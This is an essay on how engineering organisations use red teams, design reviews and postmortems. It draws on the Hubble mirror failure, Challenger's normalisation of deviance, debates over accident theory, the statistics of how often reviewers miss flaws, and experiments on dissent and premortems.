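# Red teaming, design review and postmortems in engineering organisations

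## What red teams, design reviews and postmortems are

Engineering organisations use red teams, design reviews and postmortems to check their beliefs about their own systems. A red team attacks a system, plan or belief as an opponent or sceptic would, and reports what it finds. A design review is a formal examination of a design and its supporting evidence by people other than its designers, before the project may proceed. A postmortem is a written investigation of a failure that reconstructs what happened, explains why, and assigns corrective actions. Spaceflight, aviation, defence and software organisations all use some version of these practices, and companies that build AI systems have adopted them too.

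The main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope illustrates the problem that red teams, design reviews and postmortems are meant to solve. Around 1981 NASA's contractor, the Perkin-Elmer Corporation, was polishing the mirror, a glass disc 2.4 metres across. Opticians repeatedly reflect light off such a mirror, compare the result with an optical template, and polish away the difference. Perkin-Elmer's template came from a reflective null corrector, an instrument with two small mirrors and a lens whose spacings had to be right to within 10 micrometres. To align it, staff used a second device, the inverse null corrector, which imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror. This test should have produced straight interference fringes, but the fringes showed spherical aberration, a distortion that no realignment would remove.

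When the odd test result appeared, the estimated cost of the contract had grown several-fold, the schedule had slipped, and the programme faced possible cancellation. Perkin-Elmer's optical division blamed the distortion on the inverse null corrector and carried on. It also discounted a test with a different instrument, built only from lenses, that showed spherical aberration in the finished mirror. The telescope went into orbit in April 1990 and could not focus. According to NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), the lens in the reflective null corrector was 1.3 millimetres out of place, and the error in the mirror's shape was ten times the tolerance.

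Perkin-Elmer's reasoning had some merit. Its engineers believed that only the reflective null corrector could measure the mirror to a hundredth of a wavelength of light, so when a cruder instrument gave a different result, they trusted the finer one. But an instrument too crude to certify a fine tolerance may still be accurate enough to catch a gross error. The investigators calculated that the inverse null corrector was accurate to 0.14 of a wavelength, about a third of the error it had shown, and the lens-only instrument to 0.02. They admitted that they were judging with hindsight.

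An organisation has epistemic integrity when its beliefs about its own systems follow the evidence, including unwelcome evidence. This is a property of the whole organisation, and worried individuals are not enough to secure it. NASA's investigators learned from testimony that some of Perkin-Elmer's technical staff were deeply concerned about the discrepant data. The head of metrology and the division manager dealt with those concerns, and nobody took them outside the division. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Lew Allen, who chaired the investigation, said senior personnel had dismissed the data as the product of faulty test equipment.

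### Red teams

A red team starts with a mandate from someone with the power to act on the result, who sets an objective such as reaching a particular server room and leaving with a hard drive. The scope defines which buildings, networks or assumptions the team may attack. The rules of engagement then specify, for example, which systems are off-limits, how much damage to locks and doors the client will tolerate, and whom to call if something goes wrong. Professionals who break into buildings for these exercises often carry a letter of authorisation in case a guard catches them.

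The attack usually begins with reconnaissance. A team attacking a computer network looks for a way in, searches the first machine it controls for passwords to others, and repeats the process until it reaches its objective. Defenders know about an ordinary penetration test in advance, but a red team normally gives them no warning, so the exercise also tests whether anyone notices the intrusion. Afterwards the team reports its route and the weaknesses it used. The system's owners must then fix each weakness or knowingly accept the risk, and a careful client has the team test the repaired system again.

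A successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that these attackers did not find a way through with the skills, time and rules they had. A narrow scope can make failure almost certain.

A red team can also target a plan or a belief. At Perkin-Elmer, the useful assignment would have been to suppose that the reflective null corrector was wrong and work out how anyone would know. Late in the project, an advisory group did something close to this when it warned of a gross error and suggested simple tests for one. Management did not seriously consider the tests, partly because of cost and schedule. The investigators concluded that the main reason was that nobody thought such an error likely.

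How an organisation responds to a red team's attack matters as much as the attack. Steve Spear, a senior lecturer at MIT, argues in MIT Sloan's *These 3 'tripwires' can turn your team's success into failure* that red teams should find flaws before an organisation makes commitments it cannot reverse. He cites an exercise held before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which junior Japanese officers played the Americans and won. Their admirals decided that the juniors had misunderstood the test.

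### Design reviews

Design reviews take place at fixed stages, each before a more expensive kind of work begins. *Systems Engineering Processes and Requirements* (NASA, 2023) sets out a long sequence of them, two of which are common across aerospace and defence. At the preliminary design review, the project team must show that the preliminary design meets all requirements with acceptable risk and within cost and schedule before detailed design can start. At the critical design review, the team must show that the detailed design is mature enough for full-scale fabrication, assembly, integration and testing. Fixing a flaw found at the preliminary review takes some redrawing, but after the critical review it may mean scrapping hardware.

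The entry criteria for either review require the project to have completed the earlier reviews and resolved the actions they demanded, or at least to have a timely plan for resolving them. The technical team, the project manager and the chair of the review also agree in advance on the agenda, the success criteria and the instructions to the board. This is practical, but it gives the people under review a say in how they are judged.

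The project then hands over its evidence package. For a critical design review, this includes build specifications, supporting analyses, test plans, risk assessments and a list of every single-point failure (a fault that can defeat the system by itself), with the reason for accepting each one. The board compares the package with the success criteria. NASA has about twenty criteria for each of the two reviews.

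The board's findings become action items. *Critical Design Review for Unmanned Missions* (1995) requires the board to send a written report to the responsible manager. The manager must answer each finding in writing to the convening authority, the official on whose behalf the board sits, who must approve the answers, so the manager cannot quietly drop a finding. A named official decides separately, at what NASA calls a key decision point, whether the project is ready for its next phase. Many reviews at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center lead up to such decisions.

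American defence programmes work similarly. The Defense Acquisition University's (DAU) guidance *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* lists both reviews among those that a programme manager must hold unless a waiver applies. DAU's *Technical Reviews and Audits* adds that the timing should follow the completion of key events, not arbitrary calendar dates. If the date is fixed in advance, the board may review an unfinished design.

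A review board can judge only the information it receives. NASA's reviewers knew that Perkin-Elmer would rely on a single instrument to shape and verify the mirror, and they accepted the plan. They never saw the discrepant fringes, and the investigators found no sign that they had questioned the test method or shown interest in data from the work in progress. The instrument, a reflective null corrector, was also exempt from the documentation and review required for flight hardware because it counted as standard test equipment. The philosophy at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the project for NASA, was apparently to settle issues at the lowest possible level and to treat problems that surfaced at reviews as signs of bad management, which gave managers good reason not to bring problems to a review.

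### Independence

A reviewer is independent to the extent that the reviewed party does not control the reviewer's funding, career, access to information, scope of review or freedom to publish. A reviewer can be independent in some of these respects and not in others.

Perkin-Elmer's quality assurance staff lacked independence in at least two ways. They reported to the manager of the telescope project, so their careers depended on the person whose schedule they might have to delay. They also lacked information, because the division assembled the null correctors behind a door with a cipher lock and did not tell them about the work. NASA's investigators found no written evidence that the quality staff ever protested. The investigators recommended a separate reporting line to top management and clear authority to stop work. NASA's current rules also provide for engineers with formal technical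 authority whose funding does not come from the project they oversee.

The investigating board had its own limits. Its charter called for members mainly from outside NASA, but two of the six were NASA officials, and Allen directed the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which works for NASA. Another member had retired from Eastman Kodak, the company that made the backup mirror NASA did not choose. The board answered to the head of the NASA office responsible for the telescope, met in private, and had no mandate to make recommendations. It still criticised NASA severely. Readers deciding how far to trust a review should check its membership, reporting line, openness and mandate separately, because a review can be called "independent" without meeting a standard on any of them.

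### Postmortems

The Hubble investigation also illustrates how a postmortem proceeds. NASA first preserved the evidence by impounding the documents and equipment at the factory, where the reflective null corrector still stood at the top of its test tower. The board refused any test that might disturb the corrector, because it was the best remaining record of the mirror's true shape and a repair would depend on it.

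The next step is to establish the timeline. The board reconstructed it from interviews and poor surviving records. An employee's notebook contained a test image from June 1982. When the board repeated the test in July 1990, it got virtually the same image, so the equipment had not shifted between the two tests.

To find the cause, the board used a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure to the events that could have produced it. Three possible causes remained: someone had put the lens in backwards, used the wrong glass, or set the spacing incorrectly. The spacing error seemed the least likely, given the care that went into setting the spacing, but measurements ruled out the other two.

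The board then asked how the error could have happened. To set the lens, an operator had to bounce a beam of light off the polished end of a measuring rod. A cap with a small hole covered the end, and its non-reflecting coating had broken away beside the hole. The beam apparently bounced off the bare patch instead of the rod, which put the lens 1.3 millimetres out. The adjusting screws could not move the lens far enough, so someone inserted spacers. When the board re-enacted the procedure, it found the mistake easy to make, "even probable". The records that could have confirmed this account were missing, so NASA presents it only as the most likely explanation.

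That finding shows the reasoning behind the blameless review, a postmortem that assumes people acted reasonably on what they knew, so that they will say what they did. Concluding that the operator was careless would have ended the inquiry with one person, but an organisation can change the damaged cap, the missing cross-check and the closed door. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's book on running large software services, makes the practical argument that people who expect punishment will not reveal problems. The assumption of good faith is a rule for conducting the inquiry, and it may be false in a particular case. It is also hard to keep to, because an account of what led to an outage identifies somebody's actions even when it leaves out the name.

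Google has its teams decide in advance which events will trigger a postmortem. Common triggers are visible downtime beyond a threshold, any data loss, a monitoring failure, and an intervention by the engineer on call, such as withdrawing a new release. The last trigger can lead to a postmortem of a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or a last defence. Near misses provide much of the same evidence as accidents, with far less harm. They are also easy to misread as proof that the system is safe, which can lead to the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known anomaly as normal. Once a team has drafted a postmortem, senior engineers check, among other things, whether the analysis is deep enough and whether the planned fixes have the right priority.

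Closure is the verified completion of a corrective action that a review or investigation recommended. Finishing the report is not enough, because a corrective action protects nobody until someone carries it out. In a talk on the subject, Medrano Llama (2022) shows Google's model postmortem of an invented 66-minute outage of a Shakespeare search service, with the status "Complete, action items in progress". Similarly, ten months after investigators published their report on the Hubble Space Telescope, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found NASA's test procedures still fragmented and poorly supervised, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. The problems extended to the $60 million camera that NASA was building to correct the telescope's vision.

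### How the practices differ

| Practice | When it happens | What it tests | Who does it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | Whenever there is a plan, prototype or working system to attack | Whether an opponent or sceptic can defeat it | In-house or hired attackers who did not build it | Anything outside the scope, or beyond the team's skill and time |
| Design review | At set stages, before the next commitment | Whether the design and its evidence justify proceeding | A board of people other than the designers | Errors made later in fabrication, and data missing from the package |
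| Postmortem | After a failure or near miss | Why it happened and what would prevent another | Those involved, with senior reviewers, or a separate board | Failures that have not happened yet, and causes that left no record |

### Where the terms come from

The term "red team" comes from simulations that the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran for the US military in the early 1960s, in which red stood for the Soviet side and blue for the American. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, soon had a red team and a blue team argue over which contractor should get the contract for an experimental aircraft. People in computer security later adopted both terms.

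Staged design reviews developed in the same decade, in American missile programmes and in Apollo, where many contractors had to build parts that would fit together. Accident boards have a longer history in transport. Britain appointed railway inspectors in 1840, and they soon began investigating crashes. In the United States, Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967 and later separated it from the Department of Transportation, so that the investigators would not belong to the department that regulates and promotes transport.

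Software companies borrowed from this tradition. Google traces blameless culture to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill. The phrase "blameless postmortem" is more recent. A commenter on Tom's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* claims to have coined it in a post on the engineering blog of Etsy, an online marketplace. Google's book cites that post.

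## Why organisations lose sight of their own risks

Perkin-Elmer delivered Hubble's mirror despite test readings that showed it was flawed. Since the 1970s, sociologists and organisation theorists have tried to explain how competent people can have evidence of a danger and not act on it. They have relied mostly on records of disasters. They disagree about how far an organisation can protect itself, and therefore about what red teams, design reviews and postmortems should look for.

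### Warnings that pile up unnoticed

For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner analysed 84 accident reports that the British government had published over eleven years, as Choo (2008) recounts in *Organizational disasters*. Turner concluded that disasters have a long incubation period, in which events that contradict the organisation's beliefs about its hazards accumulate unnoticed or misunderstood. An event such as an operator's slip then combines with the accumulated faults to trigger the disaster. Turner considered the nature of that last error relatively unimportant because so much had already gone wrong.

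Turner gave four reasons why organisations overlook their own risks. People hold rigid assumptions, which lead them to dismiss complaints from outsiders or to fix on a familiar problem that hides a larger one. The relevant facts are scattered or buried in noise. Safety rules fall out of date, so nobody remarks on violations. And people are reluctant to fear the worst. Some of this neglect is inherent in being an organisation. In a passage that the 2023 retrospective *Barry Turner* reproduces, he suggested that organisations achieve a minimum of coordination by getting their decision-makers to "neglect the same kinds of consideration".

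One of Choo's examples is Merck's handling of the painkiller Vioxx. A trial published in 2000 found that patients on Vioxx were four times as likely to have a heart attack or stroke as patients on naproxen, a competing drug. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting people, much as Perkin-Elmer had blamed its second instrument for the odd fringes. A trial comparing only the two drugs could not rule this out. Merck kept selling Vioxx until 2004, when a trial against a placebo found double the risk.

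Barings, a London merchant bank, failed to fix a problem that its own internal auditors had found. In mid-1994 they objected that Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, was in charge of both the trading and the office that processed the trades. Four senior executives saw the report, but by February 1995 nobody had separated the two jobs, and losses of about $1 billion from Leeson's unauthorised trading had bankrupted the bank.

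If Turner is right, a postmortem that stops at the triggering error misses most of what led to the failure, and a design review should collect facts from several departments, including complaints from outside. A red team would be most useful when testing assumptions that everyone shares. However, the American sociologist Charles Perrow pointed out that accident investigations examine only systems that failed, not similar ones that didn't. Organisations that never have a disaster may ignore just as many warnings. Turner's reports can therefore show what disasters have in common, but not how often an ignored warning leads to one.

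### How an anomaly becomes acceptable

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist at Columbia University, studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and found that engineers had noticed a warning sign, analysed it, documented it and accepted it. The term "normalisation of deviance" comes from this research, which she revisits in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2024).

The process begins when a part behaves in a way its designers did not expect. Engineers investigate in good faith, find an explanation and perhaps a fix, and judge the risk acceptable. The next flight goes well, which seems to confirm their judgement. When the anomaly returns slightly worse, they compare it with what they accepted last time rather than with the original design expectation. The decisions are alarming only when taken together, because each one looks routine. Novelty makes this more likely. The shuttle was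 unlike any earlier vehicle, so its engineers expected anomalies on every part, and one more did not stand out.

Vaughan found in the archives that people had largely followed the safety rules before the Challenger accident, contrary to the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. An audit for violations would therefore have caught little. NASA's four levels of adversarial review did not help much either. The engineering case for each launch passed through all four, the last with about 150 people present. Each level fixed the problems it found before passing the case upward, so the case increasingly supported the working engineers' first judgement. The reviews rarely delayed a launch for a technical reason.

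Vaughan also describes structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides up people and information keeps one part from knowing what another knows, even though nobody is concealing anything. A review board can counter some of this by asking the project to state before testing which results would be unacceptable, and by holding later results to that standard. A red team that took no part in the earlier decisions may also see the anomaly afresh. But it will lack the experience engineers use to recognise harmless anomalies, which are common in a new machine. An organisation has to proceed despite some anomalies if it is to launch anything, which is why normalisation is much easier to see afterwards.

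In the 1970s, the American theorists of organisational learning Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished single-loop from double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, people correct their actions to meet a goal, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. In double-loop learning, they ask whether the goal or the assumption behind it is right, as someone might ask why the thermostat is set to that temperature. Inserting spacers to set the lens in Perkin-Elmer's instrument was a single-loop correction. A double-loop response would have been to ask whether the measurement that led to such a large adjustment was wrong.

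Argyris thought organisations avoid double-loop learning, which means questioning the assumptions behind their actions, because it embarrasses whoever made those assumptions. People learn to avoid the subject and not to mention that they are avoiding it. The same thing can happen in a postmortem. "Replace the damaged cap" is easier to assign and close than "stop letting one instrument overrule all the others", because the second action item challenges a decision that somebody senior made.

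### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He looked at two properties of a system. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines the first, interactive complexity, as the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It defines the second, tight coupling, as a condition in which a change in one part rapidly changes others, with little slack in which to intervene. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will sometimes combine into an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

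Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that adding safeguards, the usual response to risk, makes a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Backups can also encourage people to take more risks.

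*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) uses an imaginary aircraft to show how backups can add risk. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, one failed engine in ten explodes and destroys the aircraft, and the aircraft can fly on a single engine. The chance of disaster, from an explosion or the loss of every engine, is about 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four. The extra engines almost eliminate the risk of losing all power, but they double the number of engines that can explode. A low enough chance of explosion would reverse the result, so backups can still make an aircraft safer, but the calculation has to include the safeguard's own failures.

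Perrow also doubted that one organisation could combine the central control that a tightly coupled system needs with the reliance on the judgement of people on the spot that an interactively complex one needs. Tight coupling leaves no time to debate a response, and complex interactions produce surprises that no rulebook covers.

The high-reliability school argued that some organisations handle great danger with few catastrophes. Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and their colleagues studied two examples, American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. A carrier has a strict chain of command, yet the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can abort a landing. At least three people share control over how the gear that stops a landing aircraft is set. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described five habits of such organisations: they are preoccupied with failure, reluctant to simplify, attentive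 to front-line operations, committed to resilience, and willing to defer to expertise over rank. These habits need constant upkeep, according to *Mindful organizing in patients' contributions to primary care medication safety* (2018).

Their best argument is that big accidents usually follow smaller ones that serve as warnings, and that organisations can learn to catch these. Perrow's own findings support them. He wrote that most accidents in risky systems came from a preventable major failure, and that only "a substantial minority" came from unexpected interactions. A 2025 survey, *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, adds that some complex and tightly coupled systems, such as nuclear weapons, have very low accident rates. Nobody has built a method of incident analysis on Perrow's theory. Complexity and coupling are hard to measure, so it is easy to decide after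 an accident that the system must have had plenty of both.

Dulac and colleagues, who are engineers, criticise both the high-reliability researchers and Perrow. They argue that the high-reliability researchers studied systems that are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. The sailor on the aircraft carrier can make only one simple decision, to abort. They add that nearly any surviving organisation would pass Roberts's test of high reliability, which is that it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. They object that Perrow treats backups as almost the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also remove a hazard, substitute a safer material or simplify the design, and these measures often reduce complexity.

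That last objection seems right, and Perrow (1999) moved some way towards it in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*. He proposed splitting systems into units connected by monitored links, even though this makes them less efficient. He also wanted safety measures designed in from the start, because those added later cause a disproportionate share of accidents. Finally, he wanted organisations to build in scepticism through explicit roles, which is close to arguing for standing red teams.

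Much of the dispute is therefore about which systems each side has in mind, but nobody has shown whether vigilance alone can make a complex, tightly coupled system safe. Design reviewers should ask how each proposed safeguard could itself cause a failure, and do so early, while the design is still easy to simplify. Red teams should test combinations of small faults, including faults in the safeguards. The high-reliability school would put most of the effort into postmortems of near misses, and Perrow's estimate that most accidents are preventable supports that choice.

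### The case for organised pessimism

The American political scientists Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm thought the underlying trouble was optimism. In *The arrogance of optimism* (1988), they argued that managers should assume every plan contains errors and should "institutionalize disappointment". In practice this means having independent experts work out how a plan could fail and how bad each failure would be. One method they borrowed from engineering is to list the ways each component can fail and trace the effect of each failure on the whole system.

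In 1952 a joint military and civilian group took up the poor reliability of American military electronics. The group believed that complex equipment involved too many interactions for even the most careful design review to catch. It wanted engineers to run new equipment for thousands of hours under heat, cold and vibration until it failed, and then remove the weaknesses. Red teams apply much the same reasoning to networks and plans.

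People report good news to their superiors more readily than bad news. During the Vietnam War, the New York Times reported that Buddhists had taken over the radio station in Hue. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, telephoned the American consul there, who denied it. The consul later admitted to a Times journalist that the report was true, and that he could tell from the way Rusk asked that Rusk did not want it to be. By contrast, Landau and Chisholm describe a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a wrench on deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. The officer in charge stopped all landings, diverted the aircraft in the air and had hundreds of people search the deck. The next day the ship held a ceremony to commend the sailor.

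Landau and Chisholm admit that pessimism is hard to sustain. Leaders win support for programmes by promising success, and a manager who dwells on failure looks indecisive. A red team or review board therefore needs to sit outside the line of command. They write that a special unit of this sort in the Apollo programme reviewed every critical decision, including launches. Football coaches, whom they also admire, study film of both successful and failed plays, but few engineering organisations hold a postmortem after a success.

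Their evidence is a set of well-chosen stories, and they do not look for pessimistic organisations that failed anyway or optimistic ones that did fine. Pessimism can also produce more warnings than anyone can use. According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle had a little over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and more than 3,000 waivers in force at any time, each allowing flight with a potential problem not fully resolved. A list that long does little to help a decision-maker choose what to fix.

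### How much a second reviewer adds

Landau and Chisholm describe a petty officer on a nuclear-powered ship who complained that nobody trusted his work. His supervisor replied that the probability of even two knowledgeable, attentive people making the same mistake at the same time "approaches zero". This is true only if their mistakes are independent, meaning that one person's error doesn't make the other's more likely.

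Suppose each reviewer misses a certain flaw with probability *q* = 0.30. If two reviewers err independently, both miss it with probability 0.30 × 0.30, or 9%. Now suppose that a fraction *β* = 0.30 of each reviewer's misses are common-cause errors, which come from something the reviewers share, such as the same training or the same faulty data. Reliability engineers use the beta-factor formula for duplicated machinery with this problem:

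*P*(both miss) = *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)² = 0.09 + 0.21² ≈ 13.4%.

The first term covers shared misses, where both reviewers fail together. The second covers the remaining misses, which coincide only by chance. Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term, so with these numbers, a hundred reviewers of the same kind would still miss the flaw 9% of the time, no better than two independent reviewers.

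The formula assumes that every reviewer has the same miss rate and that a shared cause defeats all of them at once. It also ignores a small overlap between the two terms, which would move the answer by less than half a percentage point. The assumption about shared causes matters more. Suppose instead that the reviewers share nothing, but half of all flaws are easy, with a 10% miss rate, and half are hard, with a 50% miss rate. The average is still 30%, and two reviewers both miss 13% of flaws, almost the same as before. With more reviewers, the two models part company:

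| Number of reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 30% of misses have a common cause | All miss, if half the flaws are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 13.4% | 13% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 9.9% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 9.0% | 1.6% |

An organisation that knows only how often pairs of its reviewers miss the same flaw cannot tell whether to hire more reviewers like them or someone different. More reviewers will help if the flaws are hard to find, but not if the reviewers share a blind spot. In that case, lowering *β*, the share of each reviewer's misses that come from the blind spot, will help. Cutting *β* from 0.30 to 0.10 reduces the chance that three reviewers all miss a flaw from 9.9% to 5.0%.

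A backup doesn't help if the same cause disables both it and the main system. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, a number too large for the guidance software shut down both the main computer and its backup, which ran the same software. On a Lockheed L-1011 airliner, the same maintenance staff left the oil seals off all three engines. Engineers try to reduce such errors by having separate teams design each backup differently. But Downer notes that teams with similar professional backgrounds tend to arrive at similar designs when they are given the problem in similar terms. Reviewers in the same position presumably tend to reach similar conclusions.

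### What a clean report is worth

When a review finds nothing, the system may be sound or the reviewers may have missed something. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw before review, and reviewers find such flaws 60% of the time. Out of 100 such systems, 50 are flawed, and the reviewers pass 20 of them. They also pass the 50 sound ones. So a system that passes still has a 20 in 70 chance, or about 29%, of having a serious flaw.

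If a narrow scope cuts the detection rate to 30%, the reviewers pass 35 of the 50 flawed systems. Then 35 of the 85 clean reports are wrong, so a system with a clean report still has a 41% chance of a flaw. In general, a clean report multiplies the odds of a flaw by the reviewers' miss rate, which is 0.4 in the first case and 0.7 in the second.

This calculation assumes that reviewers never report a serious flaw in a sound system. If they did so for 20% of sound systems, a clean report from the better review would leave a 33% chance of a flaw. The calculation also assumes that someone knows the starting probability and the detection rate, and usually nobody does. Organisations could estimate the detection rate by planting known flaws and counting how many the reviewers find, though planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Finally, the calculation assumes that readers see the report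 whatever its result.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who publishes

Whoever controls a review can make it less likely to detect flaws without anyone lying. The simplest way is to limit its scope. A report can be accurate about every system the reviewers examined and still miss a flaw in one they were not allowed to examine. The person who set the scope may have meant no harm. Turner observed that powerful groups get to specify which hazards they recognise, and a scope often covers only what the client already worries about.

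Payment influences reviews more indirectly. A client can buy five days of testing instead of twenty. It can also choose among several honest firms and rehire the one that causes the least trouble, which over time may favour less thorough reviewers even if no reviewer changes a finding. Individuals face pressure too. Dulac and colleagues quote Barrett, who observed in an analysis of NASA's contractors that people find it harder to raise negative information when their employer could lose a major customer. The observation is plausible, but it does not measure how much information the pressure suppresses.

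Control over publication can do as much damage as a narrow scope. Suppose a company can commission two independent reviews, each with the original 60% detection rate, and publishes only one clean report if it gets one. A flawed system now has a 64% chance of producing a clean report, since both reviews would have to find the flaw to prevent it. A reader who believes the published review was the only one will estimate a 29% risk that the system is flawed, when the correct figure is 39%. This error can occur even if both sets of reviewers work honestly and everything in the published report is accurate.

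Disclosure partly corrects the problem, because a reader who knows the scope, the time allowed, the reviewers' access and the number of reviews commissioned can discount a clean report accordingly. But it does not make a weak review stronger. With the narrow scope, a fully informed reader whose estimate started at 50% still ends at 41%.

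## Controlled experiments on dissent, foresight and inspection

Case histories can't show how a project would have gone with a different review, because each project is carried out only once. In an experiment, researchers give similar people the same task and change one thing, such as whether somebody argues against the plan. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested several parts of red teams, design reviews and postmortems this way. Most participants were students or strangers working together for an hour or so, which limits how far the results apply to engineering organisations.

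### Assigned and authentic dissent

A devil's advocate is someone appointed to argue against the option a group prefers. In a related technique, dialectical inquiry, the critic also proposes a rival plan. The Catholic Church introduced the devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and dropped the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited one of her actual critics, the journalist Christopher Hitchens, to make the case against her. Psychologists have since tested whether it matters if the critic sincerely holds the opposing view.

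In a 1990 meta-analysis, the management researcher Charles Schwenk statistically combined the results of laboratory experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. The experiments usually compared these techniques with the "expert approach", in which people receive a recommendation without organised criticism. According to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) summary, Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, reach a similar conclusion about both techniques. However, part of the gain may come from the extra arguments a critique provides rather than from having an opponent.

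Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, begun in 1998, groups of four sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to choose one of eight levels of compensation, from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and every participant favoured less than $150,000. The messages participants received from the other members were written in advance. Depending on the condition, one scripted member agreed with the participant, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

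Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position. Nemeth's explanation is that nobody can persuade someone who is playing a role, so the others have little reason to engage.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested whether a better-matched devil's advocate would close the gap. Groups of four discussed a management problem over eight rounds, again with a scripted dissenter. The group either did not know the devil's advocate's real opinion, knew it was the opposite of the assigned position, or knew it was the same. The last condition differed from authentic dissent only in that the experimenter had asked the devil's advocate to argue the position. Participants who faced the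 authentic dissenter still came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, than those in any of the three devil's advocate conditions.

These experiments measured thoughts and proposed solutions, not whether anyone reached a correct decision. Schwenk's studies compared having a devil's advocate with having no critic, and ranking authentic dissent above devil's advocacy doesn't settle that question. The two sets of results are compatible, because an assigned critic may help a little, though less than a sincere one.

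Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, found a similar result with 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies. They formed groups of three in which either everyone had privately preferred the same option or one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Groups tended to seek out information that supported their favourite option, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, partly because it affected how confident the groups were.

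An assigned devil's advocate may still help when group members really disagree. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) reports an experiment in which three-person groups repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. Groups that contained real disagreement and also used a devil's advocate were less inclined to persist with a losing choice. However, De Dreu and Weingart warn that the benefits of disagreement disappear quickly as conflict intensifies.

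The lesson for a red team that attacks a belief is to recruit people who doubt it. Perkin-Elmer already had staff who were worried about the discrepant fringes, and on this evidence they would have made better critics than a colleague told to play the sceptic. The lesson applies less to a red team that attacks a network or a building, because an intruder who comes back with the hard drive has shown that the security can be beaten, whatever he believed about it.

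### Imagining that the plan has failed

The premortem, devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, is an exercise in which a team assumes its plan has failed and explains why. Collins, in *The premortem*, describes the usual procedure. After a briefing on the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each member privately writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally hold back out of politeness or for political reasons. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. Afterwards the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

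Klein's example comes from a military project to build software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a team member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. It turned out that the developers knew of a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

The statistic usually cited for the premortem is wrong. In Harvard Business Review's *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", crediting research published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins compared this claim with what the researchers had measured. Participants gave about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they assumed it had certainly occurred than when they considered that it might.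 The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality, so the result does not support the word "correctly".

A team that lists thirteen reasons for failure instead of ten gains only if one of the extra three is a real danger it would otherwise have missed. The other two take time to consider, and a longer list can make the important item easier to overlook.

In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem itself. They had 178 university students each use one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic. According to Collins, students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. Their confidence also recovered the most once they had thought of solutions. But the experiment measured confidence, not the quality of the plan. These changes in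 confidence were improvements only if the students had been overconfident at first and their solutions would have worked.

A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes, comes closer to measuring quality. It involved 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in teams of four to six. The researchers trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem, then gave it 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had a contact fuse. Senior academics scored the answers without knowing which method had produced them. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan.

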